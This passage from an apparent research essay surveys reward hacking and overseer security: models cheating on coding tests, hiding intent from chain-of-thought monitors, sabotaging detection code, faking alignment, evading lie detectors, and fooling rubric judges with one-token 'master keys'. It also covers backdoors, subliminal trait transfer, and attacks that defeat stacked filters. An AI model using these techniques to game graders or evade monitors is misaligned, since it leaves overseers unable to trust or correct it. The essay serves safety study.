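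The result comes from one company's models and a few kinds of cheating, so it doesn't show how much of this pressure other models could withstand. But it suggests a problem for factored evaluation. A judge might accurately answer the small question "Does the reasoning show an attempt to cheat?" until the answer affects the reward. After that, the model can learn to change its reasoning without changing its behaviour.

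In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by RL on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its Claude models and knew to be exploitable.

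The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward gaming, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

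The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks they knew to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would discover such methods by itself. But the training tasks were real, and nobody rewarded the sabotage or the deceptive reasoning. A security hole may therefore cause harm beyond the bad answers that exploit it.

Prohibiting the cheating in the prompt may not reduce it either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained by RL on coding tasks cheated in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt it had trained with, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating. The prohibition wasn't part of the model's RL training, so this is evidence about a habit it had already learned.

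During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Gaming a rubric

Unlike programming tests, which are fixed rules, factored evaluation relies on judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most detailed measurements of gaming when a judge checks an answer against each item of a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

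A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts but did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated how many of these the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* / Σ *wN*

The sum runs over all criteria on all test questions, and *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the judge has newly marked the criterion as met, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members mark it as not met. If the judge newly accepts criteria with a total weight of 10, and all three panel members reject criteria that make up 4 of that weight, the rate is 40%.

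| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly accepted criteria before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The third column is a share of all the judge's verdicts, while the last includes only newly accepted criteria, so the two aren't directly comparable. Inconsistent judging may also explain some of the high starting rates, because a borderline criterion can change from unmet to met without any gaming. The rise during training is better evidence of gaming, and it was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

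HealthBench served as an outside check on the medical models. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36.0% of wrong acceptances, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Splitting compound criteria into separate questions might prevent many mistakes of the first kind, but probably not the others.

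Some problems remained even with a more accurate judge. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model when it used the rubrics, but strong judges comparing the same models without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded an answer for including things, so adding claims could raise its score even if some of them were wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* described this danger of an incomplete list of checks in 2018. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the judges that worked without rubrics were also models with their own biases.

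Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in the judge to control the cause of the gaming. They can then identify when a model begins to exploit a bias and compare how easy different biases are to discover and exploit. Because the biases are planted, the results can't show how common natural ones are.

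Some model-based judges reward answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on mathematics and other reasoning questions, using "master keys" such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" as answers. These often earned a positive verdict, even from general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4. The researchers supplied the keys themselves, so the results don't show how quickly RL would find them. But a one-token answer is much easier to find by chance than an elaborate false argument.

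### Whether decomposition reduces gaming

No published experiment appears to have compared gaming under decomposed and undecomposed evaluation with everything else equal. Such an experiment would train the same model on the same questions with the same judge, changing only whether the judge rates the whole answer or answers separate questions about it. An independent measure of answer quality would then show how much the judge overrated the answers in each case.

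The nearest comparison is in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trained models to follow instructions using either a checklist or a single verdict on the whole answer. It tested them on IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as a word limit. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, checklist training scored 84.20%, 3.4 points higher than single-verdict training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, single-verdict training did slightly better, at 85.58%.

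The checklist may have helped the weaker judge because it was harder to game. But *Soft-SVeRL* suggests another possible explanation, that partial credit gives the model more information than a yes or no. The two versions differed both in whether they split the evaluation and in how finely they scored answers, so accuracy on IFEval can't separate the two effects.

Gunjal and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation. Their medical model did best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one rating, but they measured the quality of the final answers, not how much the training judge overrated them. Even rubric experiments may not judge the criteria very separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that a training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, but a single call to the judge settles all the criteria. An answer that misleads the judge in general could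 therefore pass several criteria at once. Separate judges with limited views might prevent this, but they could also miss problems visible only in the whole answer, like the two Paris stations, so the result of a fair comparison is hard to predict.

### Students that exploit an imperfect teacher

Imitation can fail in a similar way, if a student becomes more like its teacher while getting worse at the task. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, using three models. A 3-billion-parameter "oracle" defined the correct behaviour. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter teacher on a limited number of the oracle's outputs, then trained a 250-million-parameter student to imitate the teacher.

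In their definition, teacher hacking occurs when continued training brings the student closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. They measured both distances on prompts the student hadn't trained on. This distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which the student matches the teacher on the training prompts but not on new ones.

In one task, the teacher summarised 200,000 news articles, and the student trained on this fixed set 50 times. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. The student had begun to copy the ways the teacher differed from the oracle.

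The effect did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries during training, or when the student made only one to three passes over the fixed set. It was stronger with fewer articles and several summaries of each. Developers who distil a language model with one pass over varied data may therefore never encounter it.

Tiapkin and colleagues measured statistical distance, which doesn't show whether the student's summaries became harmful or misleading. The teacher's flaws came from limited training, so the experiment also doesn't show how a student would treat a rare security hole.

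Training on new text from the student has not always prevented the problem in later experiments. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that in on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own text, a student can reduce its penalty by repeating itself. Once the text contains a repeated passage, both models assign high probability to further repetition, so their predictions look similar. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63 without improving the student's reasoning.

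*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the result depends on the teacher. The JustRL teacher gave higher rewards to correct and shorter answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. A Qwen3-4B teacher gave higher rewards to its student's overlong, repetitive answers. The student learned to produce those answers and did not learn to reason like the teacher.

These results count against Thinking Machines' description of this training signal as "unhackable". When the student writes the preceding text, the teacher's predictions can be a poor guide to what the teacher would do itself. The method resembles RL in that the student's outputs determine which of the teacher's weaknesses affect training.

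### How often students copy a mistake

The argument for imitation depends on a student copying a teacher's mistake about as often as the teacher makes it. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this in on-policy distillation by training teachers to cut lists short after the seventh item. One teacher did this in 48.3% of samples and another in 77.9%. After 42 training steps with the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's predictions, their students did it in 25% and 63%, respectively.

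Both students' final rates were below their teachers', but the rates did not change steadily during training. At step 28, both students made the mistake in 76% of samples. The first student's teacher made it much less often, so stopping then would have produced a poor copy that exaggerated the teacher's flaw. The planted mistake was common and simple, so these figures may not apply to rare or subtle mistakes.

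*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distilled students with controls and found that distillation disproportionately passed on the teacher's errors. The imbalance grew as training relied more on the teacher. A developer therefore can't assume from a low overall imitation loss that a student will keep the teacher's strengths and lose its errors.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

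Training can pass on a flaw even after a developer deletes every demonstration that shows it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

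They also trained a teacher to be misaligned and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while the controls almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and a small change *δ* gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about *Jδ*, where *J* describes how the output responds to the parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, that step is *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. Its product with the teacher's change is

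*δ* · *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ* = *η*|*Jδ*|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly towards it, whatever the input is about. The proof covers only one small step, but the larger experiments show that the effect can persist through real training.

In factored cognition, the copies that answer subquestions come from the same model as the student. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest that an unwanted trait could return through training answers that look harmless to every judge, even if a developer starts each round from the original base model and checks the new answers carefully.

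*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also trained students on number sequences and found that some of the teacher's behaviour on benchmarks passed to them. The same study gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse to answer when a prompt contained a trigger. The teachers refused almost every time, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token could inherit much more.

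A rare flaw that appears only under special conditions may therefore be less likely than a general tendency to persist when a model is trained to imitate finished answers. This somewhat supports using imitation, but the study warns against relying on distillation to remove hidden behaviour.

### Learning to game by imitation

The demonstrations may show a model gaming the scoring method. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a weak scoring method on a small, harmless task. For example, the assistant might fill a text with the keywords a grader looks for, or write a function that works only for the listed tests. They trained GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate these examples.

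The models went on to game new kinds of tasks. When they could choose their grader, they tended to choose less knowledgeable ones. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to about 12% of a set of unrelated questions, including some about ruling the world. Training on only the programming examples did not have this broader effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar limit. GPT-4o trained on records of gaming in programming tasks scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became more active. Imitating gaming doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, and the variety of the examples may matter. In both studies, the researchers deliberately chose demonstrations of gaming, so neither shows how often an honest overseer would produce them.

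*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined a more realistic case, in which a few bad examples slip into otherwise good data. The models solved number puzzles but could also alter the tests that checked their solutions. A program could determine whether each solution was mathematically correct, so the researchers could measure gaming exactly.

Researchers first trained models to imitate a stronger model's solutions. The models learned gaming even when as few as 1% of the examples showed it, and the behaviour resurfaced when the researchers continued training with RL. The test used one kind of puzzle, with an exploit that may be easier to learn than a flaw in a human judge. But many developers also train with imitation first and RL afterwards. If a model copies a 1% rate of gaming exactly, it will produce the exploit during RL after about a hundred attempts on average, instead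 of the million in the earlier example.

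## Making the overseer harder to exploit

A model that begins RL already using an exploit in one of every hundred answers will soon earn rewards for it. Developers can try to prevent this by strengthening the overseer, so that the exploit stops working, or by limiting how far training searches for high scores, so that the exploit stays rare. Paul Christiano thought limits on the search might help but would be tricky, and he put more hope in an overseer that becomes harder to fool with each round of amplification.

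### Random failures and attacks

An overseer can fail at random, or it can fail because of something it reads. Christiano's example of a random failure is a copy of himself who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification combines several copies so that such failures become much rarer. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group's work, it will also persuade every other copy that reads it. Security amplification combines copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

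Random failures accumulate when a person relies on many subanswers, just as they do in a long argument, so amplification needs protection against them. Christiano's remedy is to have three copies discuss the question and each propose an answer. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random from the ones with the most votes. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, two or more fail together only about 0.03% of the time.

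A single failure is the difficult case, because the two good copies have to recognise each other's work. Open-ended questions don't have one right answer for good copies to agree on. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies can't tell whether anyone else's answer is good, voting is no better than picking at random. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also steer the vote. The discussion also leaves each copy less time for the question.

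RL needs reliability amplification less than imitation does. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the overseer misjudges answers at random 1% of the time, its mistakes change the average score of any answer by at most 0.01. A model trained on that average would still avoid very bad answers, whereas a model that imitates an overseer who fails 1% of the time learns to fail just as often.

This advantage disappears when the failure depends on the answer. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the system draws new answers until three judges all approve one. If each judge independently approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, only about 0.0014% of approved answers are bad. But if the bad answer exploits a flaw that all three judges share, they approve it every time. Bad answers then make up about 1.4% of approved answers, more than the model's original 1%, because the judges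 reject only good answers.

### Measuring security

Christiano measures an overseer's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, which roughly means failing to do even approximately what people want. He prefers this measure to the fraction of inputs that are bad. Even an extremely rare bad input can be easy to find with a targeted search, and RL targets its search by following increases in score.

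Christiano wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of attacking the overseer. Doubling an attacker's work each round would make an attack about a million times harder after 20 rounds, whereas adding a day of work each round would add only 20 days. The first overseer also has to be fairly secure already, because amplification can do little to secure a group of people who misbehave on ordinary questions. Christiano thought that careful people met this condition.

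The plan is to start with a person, train a model that inherits the person's weaknesses, use copies of the model to build a more secure group, and train the next model on that group. Developers could eventually use the result as a reward for a very wide search. Christiano considered this one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of such a search safely. But the plan would remove only the weaknesses that came from people. Each model may also have new weaknesses, either because training introduced them or because the model can't represent a secure overseer's behaviour.

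### Answering without reading the whole question

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, keeps any single copy from reading the whole input. Each copy receives a short message that may contain pointers to other messages. A copy checking the train journey to Lyon might see only "Does the traveller in [1] have time to reach the train in [2]?" It can then do one of four things:

1. Open a pointer and read the message behind it.
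2. Create a helper.
3. Send a helper a message, which may contain pointers the sender has never opened.
4. Reply, which ends its part of the work.

The system saves each copy's state before every message. If a helper reads something that makes it misbehave, the system still has the version that never read it. Copies can also work within a budget. Each operation uses one unit, and a copy that asks for help must give the helper part of what remains.

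An attacker chooses the original input, but the copies choose how to represent it to each other. Christiano hoped the copies would avoid creating messages that might cause trouble, so that an attacker would have to overcome their efforts as well as find a weakness. He tested the idea on imagined attacks.

In one example, a copy fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a different copy can handle each word, while another sees only that "[x] satisfies the property [y]", where [y] points to "does not satisfy [z]". The group can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading it. In a harder version, a copy fails if it even thinks of the phrase. The copies don't know which phrase to avoid, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes it difficult for an attacker to get them to think of any particular unusual phrase.

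This wouldn't work if a common phrase such as "one more" could exploit the overseer, but an overseer with that weakness would be too insecure to start with. The group could split a thousand-word message into sentences in one round and the sentences into words in another, so it wouldn't have to process a long text word by word in every round.

The copies might also discover the dangerous phrase and learn to avoid it, but Christiano did not count this as security amplification. He wanted a method that works even when the attacker is more capable than the overseer and the overseer never discovers its own weakness.

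An argument that is more convincing than it should be is a different problem because someone eventually has to judge it. Christiano suggests judging it more abstractly. One copy asks whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], other copies answer, and the first copy considers whether those steps justify accepting the conclusion. If a single step was misleading, the group can divide it further.

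The whole sequence of steps might also be misleading. In the worst case, an argument convinces the copy, a summary of how the copy evaluated it looks sound, a summary of that evaluation looks sound too, and so on without end. No number of rounds would make such an argument harder to find. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived this much scrutiny should count as unreasonable. His doubt seems too generous to the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano later described, in which nearly every step is sound but the conclusion is false.

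Some judgements can't be divided because they are immediate reactions that a person can't explain. The group can vary the details of the case and compare the reactions, look for reasons to distrust them, and treat each one as a single piece of evidence. If a thought experiment makes a copy think that some action is extraordinarily important, the group should take this into account without simply accepting it.

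### How simple the pieces have to be

Christiano also sketched a mathematical argument for why splitting questions might help. Suppose a careful person produces questions at random, using many different strategies, and let *µ*(*Q*) be the probability that question *Q* comes up. The complexity of the question is

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *µ*(*Q*)

A question that comes up one time in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits. Let *k*_A be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one copy. If the group can split every question into pieces with complexity below *k*_A, no copy reads an attack. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on one copy, and building groups out of groups could raise the required complexity again.

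The pieces do have to be simpler than the original, which isn't guaranteed. Christiano assumes that half the time, the person produces a question by thinking of another question and picking one of its *N* subquestions. If *Q′* is a subquestion of several questions *Q*ᵢ, then

*µ*(*Q′*) ≥ Σ *µ*(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*

For example, "When did this event happen?" could be a subquestion of "Did this event help cause the Great Depression?" or of "Did this event result from the Spanish flu?" When *N* is 16, a subquestion is simpler than the original question if all the questions that lead to it are together more than 32 times as likely as the original. To be simpler, it therefore has to leave out at least 5 bits of information about which question it came from. If the original has a complexity of 40 bits and 1,024 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, the subquestion has a complexity of at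 most 40 − 10 + 5 = 35 bits.

Developers could partly test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people could try about 2 million questions a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would with random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. The simplest attack could therefore have a complexity anywhere between about 27 and 100 bits. He didn't think his definition of complexity was the right one, and the argument also depends on a group behaving well whenever all its members do.

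Small pieces also make the overseer less capable. A group in which nobody reads a whole French sentence will translate it worse than a translator would. After enough rounds, the group may know no French at all and have to recommend a dictionary instead of translating. Christiano accepted this loss but hoped that an overseer limited to about the billion most common questions could still solve hard problems in large enough groups, if it learned to use outside knowledge such as dictionaries and experts. Whether this would work is the same open question as whether hard problems can be split into small parts.

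### What meta-execution leaves exposed

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety would fail. The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution. Messages and pointers are enough to build a general-purpose computer, so a group of copies could in principle run any program encoded in its input. An attacker might then take control of the group without corrupting any of its members. Each copy would answer an innocent question correctly, but together the answers would carry out the attacker's instructions.

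The objection doesn't show that a particular group will do this, since a careful one might refuse to treat its input as a program. But systems often turn out to be general-purpose computers by accident. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code to a computer makes it run short pieces of its existing code in a new order. eric_langlois suspected that any group useful enough to answer general questions would have a similar weakness.

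William Saunders added that limiting what each copy sees may make such an attack harder to notice. Someone who read the whole input might recognise it as a disguised program, but a copy that saw only one line could not. The limit would therefore make each copy safer but the group less safe. The itinerary with two Paris stations got through because of the same trade-off.

Wei Dai worried about errors in dividing questions, a task he compared to programming. A group can be immune to every phrase that would upset its members and still have a bug in how it divides questions. In the discussion of the prize, Christiano wrote that an earlier comment by Wei Dai had led him to lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He later added a note to his original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that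 it was now clear to him that meta-execution could not work on its own.

Christiano tried meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it. He also proposed an experiment in which people play the copies and try to make decisions without ever encountering a chosen idea, even when the input is designed to expose them to it. This would directly test the "magic phrase" argument and require fewer resources than most of the experiments on reward gaming.

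Developers can't rely on greater capability to make an overseer secure. A 2024 study of language models of different sizes found that size alone did not make them resistant to adversarial prompts, while training on attacks helped considerably. A study of Go programs that year found limits to this remedy. Three defences protected the programs against strategies that had previously beaten them, but new opponents found other strategies that worked.

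### Checking harder as the search grows

William_S suggested that if the overseer uses more computation on each new answer as the number of answers grows, it might never accept an exploit during RL, however long training continues.

To keep the total risk low over unlimited attempts, the overseer's chance of accepting a bad answer has to fall as attempts accumulate. Suppose its chance of accepting one on the *n*th attempt is one in a million divided by *n*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, the chance that it ever accepts one is at most about 1.64 in a million. With a constant chance of one in a million, it would almost certainly have accepted one after 5 million attempts.

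How much effort the overseer needs depends on how quickly extra effort reduces mistakes. If each additional unit of effort halves the chance of a mistake, the millionth answer needs only about 40 more units than the first. If halving the chance requires doubling the effort, the millionth answer needs a trillion times as much effort as the first, which is impractical. Having independent judges vote can come close to the first case, but adding copies of a judge that share a blind spot may not reduce mistakes at all.

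Saunders assumed that, for each exploit, any overseer above some level of computing power would reject it. Even so, training could find the exploit before the overseer reaches that level. He also suggested letting the overseer reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. When a single sceptic could veto a step, Ought's film-review judges rejected more than half of the true claims. Saunders described both ideas as hopes that someone still had to work out.

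Developers can also inspect the model during training. In a discussion with Wei Dai, Evan Hubinger proposed saving a sequence of models and having an amplified overseer check them for signs of a developing attack. If it finds one, the developers return to the last acceptable model and retrain. A binary search would find that model among a thousand in about ten inspections. This works only if the attack develops gradually and looks suspicious before it succeeds. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could list every kind of attack to look for, and pointed out that later training methods might change the model in larger jumps.

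### Penalising distance from the starting model

The usual limit on the search is a penalty based on KL divergence. If *π*₀ is the model before RL and *π* is the model in training, developers maximise

E[*r*(*X*)] − *β* KL(*π*‖*π*₀)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

*π\**(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the first formula in terms of *π\** gives *β* ln *Z* − *β* KL(*π*‖*π\**). Only the second term depends on *π*, and it is largest when *π* equals *π\**, so *π\** is the best solution.

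In the earlier example, the bad answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a score of 1, while ordinary answers score 0.5. Its odds after training are therefore

exp(0.5/*β*) / 999,999

and they are even when *β* is 0.5/ln 999,999, or about 0.036. With a *β* of 0.1, the model gives the bad answer about once in 6,700 attempts. With 0.02, it gives almost nothing else.

A strong penalty also limits how often the model gives good answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is excellent and the overseer scores it 0.8. The table shows how often a fully trained model would give each answer.

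| *β* | Excellent answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 1.5% |
| 0.04 | 59% | 8.7% |
| 0.03 | 55% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% |

As a developer relaxes a KL penalty, good answers become more common at first, but an exploit with a higher score eventually displaces them. A penalty weak enough to make excellent answers common can therefore also make the exploit common. The developer sees only the overseer's average score, which increases with each row of the table. To choose *β* well, the developer would need to know how rare the exploit is and how high it scores.

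A penalty can fail more completely if scores have no upper limit. Suppose that for every number *k* there is an exploit with a starting probability of *e*⁻ᵏ and a score of *k*². When *k* is 100, a model that gives this exploit once in a thousand attempts has moved about 0.09 nats from where it started and gained 10 points on average. When *k* is 10,000, a model that gives it once in a million attempts has moved about 0.01 nats and gained 100 points. The model can therefore raise its average score by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to where it started, without improving its ordinary answers. Research from 2024 calls this "catastrophic Goodhart". Scores between 0 and 1, such as those from a rubric, prevent this failure but not the one in the table.

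### Choosing at random from the best answers

Wei Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, announced Jessica Taylor's paper on the method in *New paper* (2015). Taylor proposed it for systems whose goals leave something out. A system that maximises its winnings on the stock market, for instance, has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

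A quantilizer ranks the answers that the starting model might give and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely each was to begin with. No answer can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so

*π*_q(*x*) ≤ *π*₀(*x*)/*q*

With *q* at 1%, the bad answer appears at most once in 10,000 attempts, however high its score. More generally, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% of the starting model's answers causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as the starting model. The same limit applies to keeping the best of 100 samples.

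A KL limit does not guarantee this for individual answers. A quantilizer at 1% has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the starting model. Another model with that divergence could give the bad answer 38% of the time if its only change were to make that answer more likely.

With the excellent answer included, the quantilizer gives these results:

| Fraction kept | Excellent answer | Bad answer |
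|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0% | 100% |

A quantilizer does much better than the KL penalty here because it uses only the ranking, so scoring far above the other top outputs doesn't make an exploit more likely to be chosen. The developer still has to choose the fraction. The method also limits rare discoveries as much as rare exploits. If the starting model would produce the best design for a drug once in a million attempts, a quantilizer at 1% will propose it at most once in 10,000. Wei Dai asked how cautious a developer would have to be, and whether such a system could compete with an ordinary RL agent that finds the best plan available.

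Taylor's method can start from human demonstrations, rank them by score and imitate only the best. This lets the system outperform the average demonstrator while staying close to things people have done. But the guarantee is only as good as the demonstrations. If people's actions have large hidden harms that large hidden benefits normally balance, the selected actions could keep the harms and lose the benefits. In factored cognition, the guarantee can also weaken with each round of training. If each round quantilizes the model from the previous round at 1%, the limit on the bad answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, then to one in 100, and after the third round there is no limit.

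### Meeting halfway

Imitation doesn't search for high scores, but Christiano's block-stacking robot showed that it can teach a weaker learner to fail. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes that the person adapt to the learner. The method uses a person called Hugh, an AI system called Arthur and a second AI system called Eva:

1. Hugh does the task while trying to look like Arthur. He must always complete it.
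2. Arthur produces his own attempt and tries to look like Hugh.
3. Eva guesses which attempt came from which. She gains a point and Arthur loses one if she is right, and the reverse happens if she is wrong.

If Eva recognises Hugh because he stacks blocks quickly, Hugh slows down. Arthur can then copy a method that works, and Hugh doesn't need to know in advance what Arthur can do.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI system can't. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI system that tries to pass as human will go after stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise match the person's score. Under Christiano's proposal, the person looks at what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars. Eva learns a new rule, and the process repeats. When the difference is subtler,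 such as the path a player takes, the person can steer an AI-controlled character with instructions like "move to this point".

This method can severely limit what Arthur learns. He can learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can imitate the other, and the method produces a system that doesn't move. Christiano expected to need amplification to restore Arthur's full ability from this shared ability, and was less certain that amplification would work here than for systems trained on approval.

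In return, nobody optimises the results of Arthur's actions. Only Hugh plans, and he is unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she can treat it as a sign that Arthur was responsible, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid causing one. This protection can fail because Arthur's training rewards whatever fools Eva. If she has a security hole, a harmful action could pass as Hugh's. Eva also has to be simple enough for Hugh to understand what gives him away.

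### Approving one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps, and developers can make them less likely by changing which rewards each step is credited for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this with *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary RL credits an action for rewards that arrive later, while MONA credits it only for its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who may consider what the action will lead to.

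In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Suppose its programs always pass trivial tests but pass thorough ones only 60% of the time. Ordinary RL then favours trivial tests, because they lead to a higher reward at the next step. Under MONA, the program's later success doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests, so if an overseer scores trivial tests 0.2 and thorough tests 0.9, training favours the thorough ones.

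Farquhar and colleagues also used a task in which a model could pass on hidden information about loan applicants, and a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect rewards it shouldn't get. In their experiments, ordinary RL learned the multi-step exploits and MONA avoided them. MONA's overseer only had to see no reason to approve the step that set up an exploit, and didn't have to detect the exploit itself.

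MONA can't prevent an exploit that fits in one step. The itinerary with two Paris stations is a single answer, so an overseer who gives it full marks will reinforce it under MONA too. The method also gives up some useful long-term strategies. An agent trained on results might discover that an odd-looking move helps much later, but under MONA it learns that move only if the overseer can see why it's useful.

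### Tests of detectors and combined limits

Each of these measures has gaps, so developers may want to combine a limit on the search with an overseer that looks for cheating. For example, in OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o as a monitor, the monitored model learned to hide its intentions once the monitor's verdict affected its reward.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers found conditions under which models trained with a lie detector don't learn to evade it. They used the detector to help label a model's answers and then trained the model on the labels. With GRPO, in which the model explores by writing its own answers, some models learned to evade the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or the KL penalty was strong enough, GRPO produced honest models. A method that trained on a fixed set of answers kept deception below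 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

The difference between the two training methods fits Wei Dai's concern about search. A model can come across a new way to fool the detector only if it writes its own answers instead of learning from fixed ones. The experiment also suggests that accuracy and search limits can partly substitute for each other, since either was sufficient when strong enough.

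An experiment published in February 2026 tested detectors that read a model's internal activity while it learned to program. Some models trained against the detectors changed their internal representations so that the detector missed their deception, and others wrote deceptive text with justifications that got past it. Combining the detector penalty with a sufficiently strong KL penalty suppressed both kinds of evasion. This is encouraging for factored evaluation, which could use a detector to answer one of its small questions. But a KL penalty strong enough to stop evasion may also stop the model from learning much else, as the excellent answer in the earlier table illustrates.

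Adding more layers of checks doesn't reliably make an overseer harder to exploit. A 2025 study tested attacks on systems that protect a language model with several filters in a row. Conventional attacks never succeeded on its catastrophic-risk scenarios, but an attack that defeated the filters one at a time succeeded in 71% of cases. The researchers designed that attack deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict what RL would find. But the results show that a 0% success rate can result from weak attacks rather than a strong defence. RL can also build up an exploit in stages if each stage raises the score.

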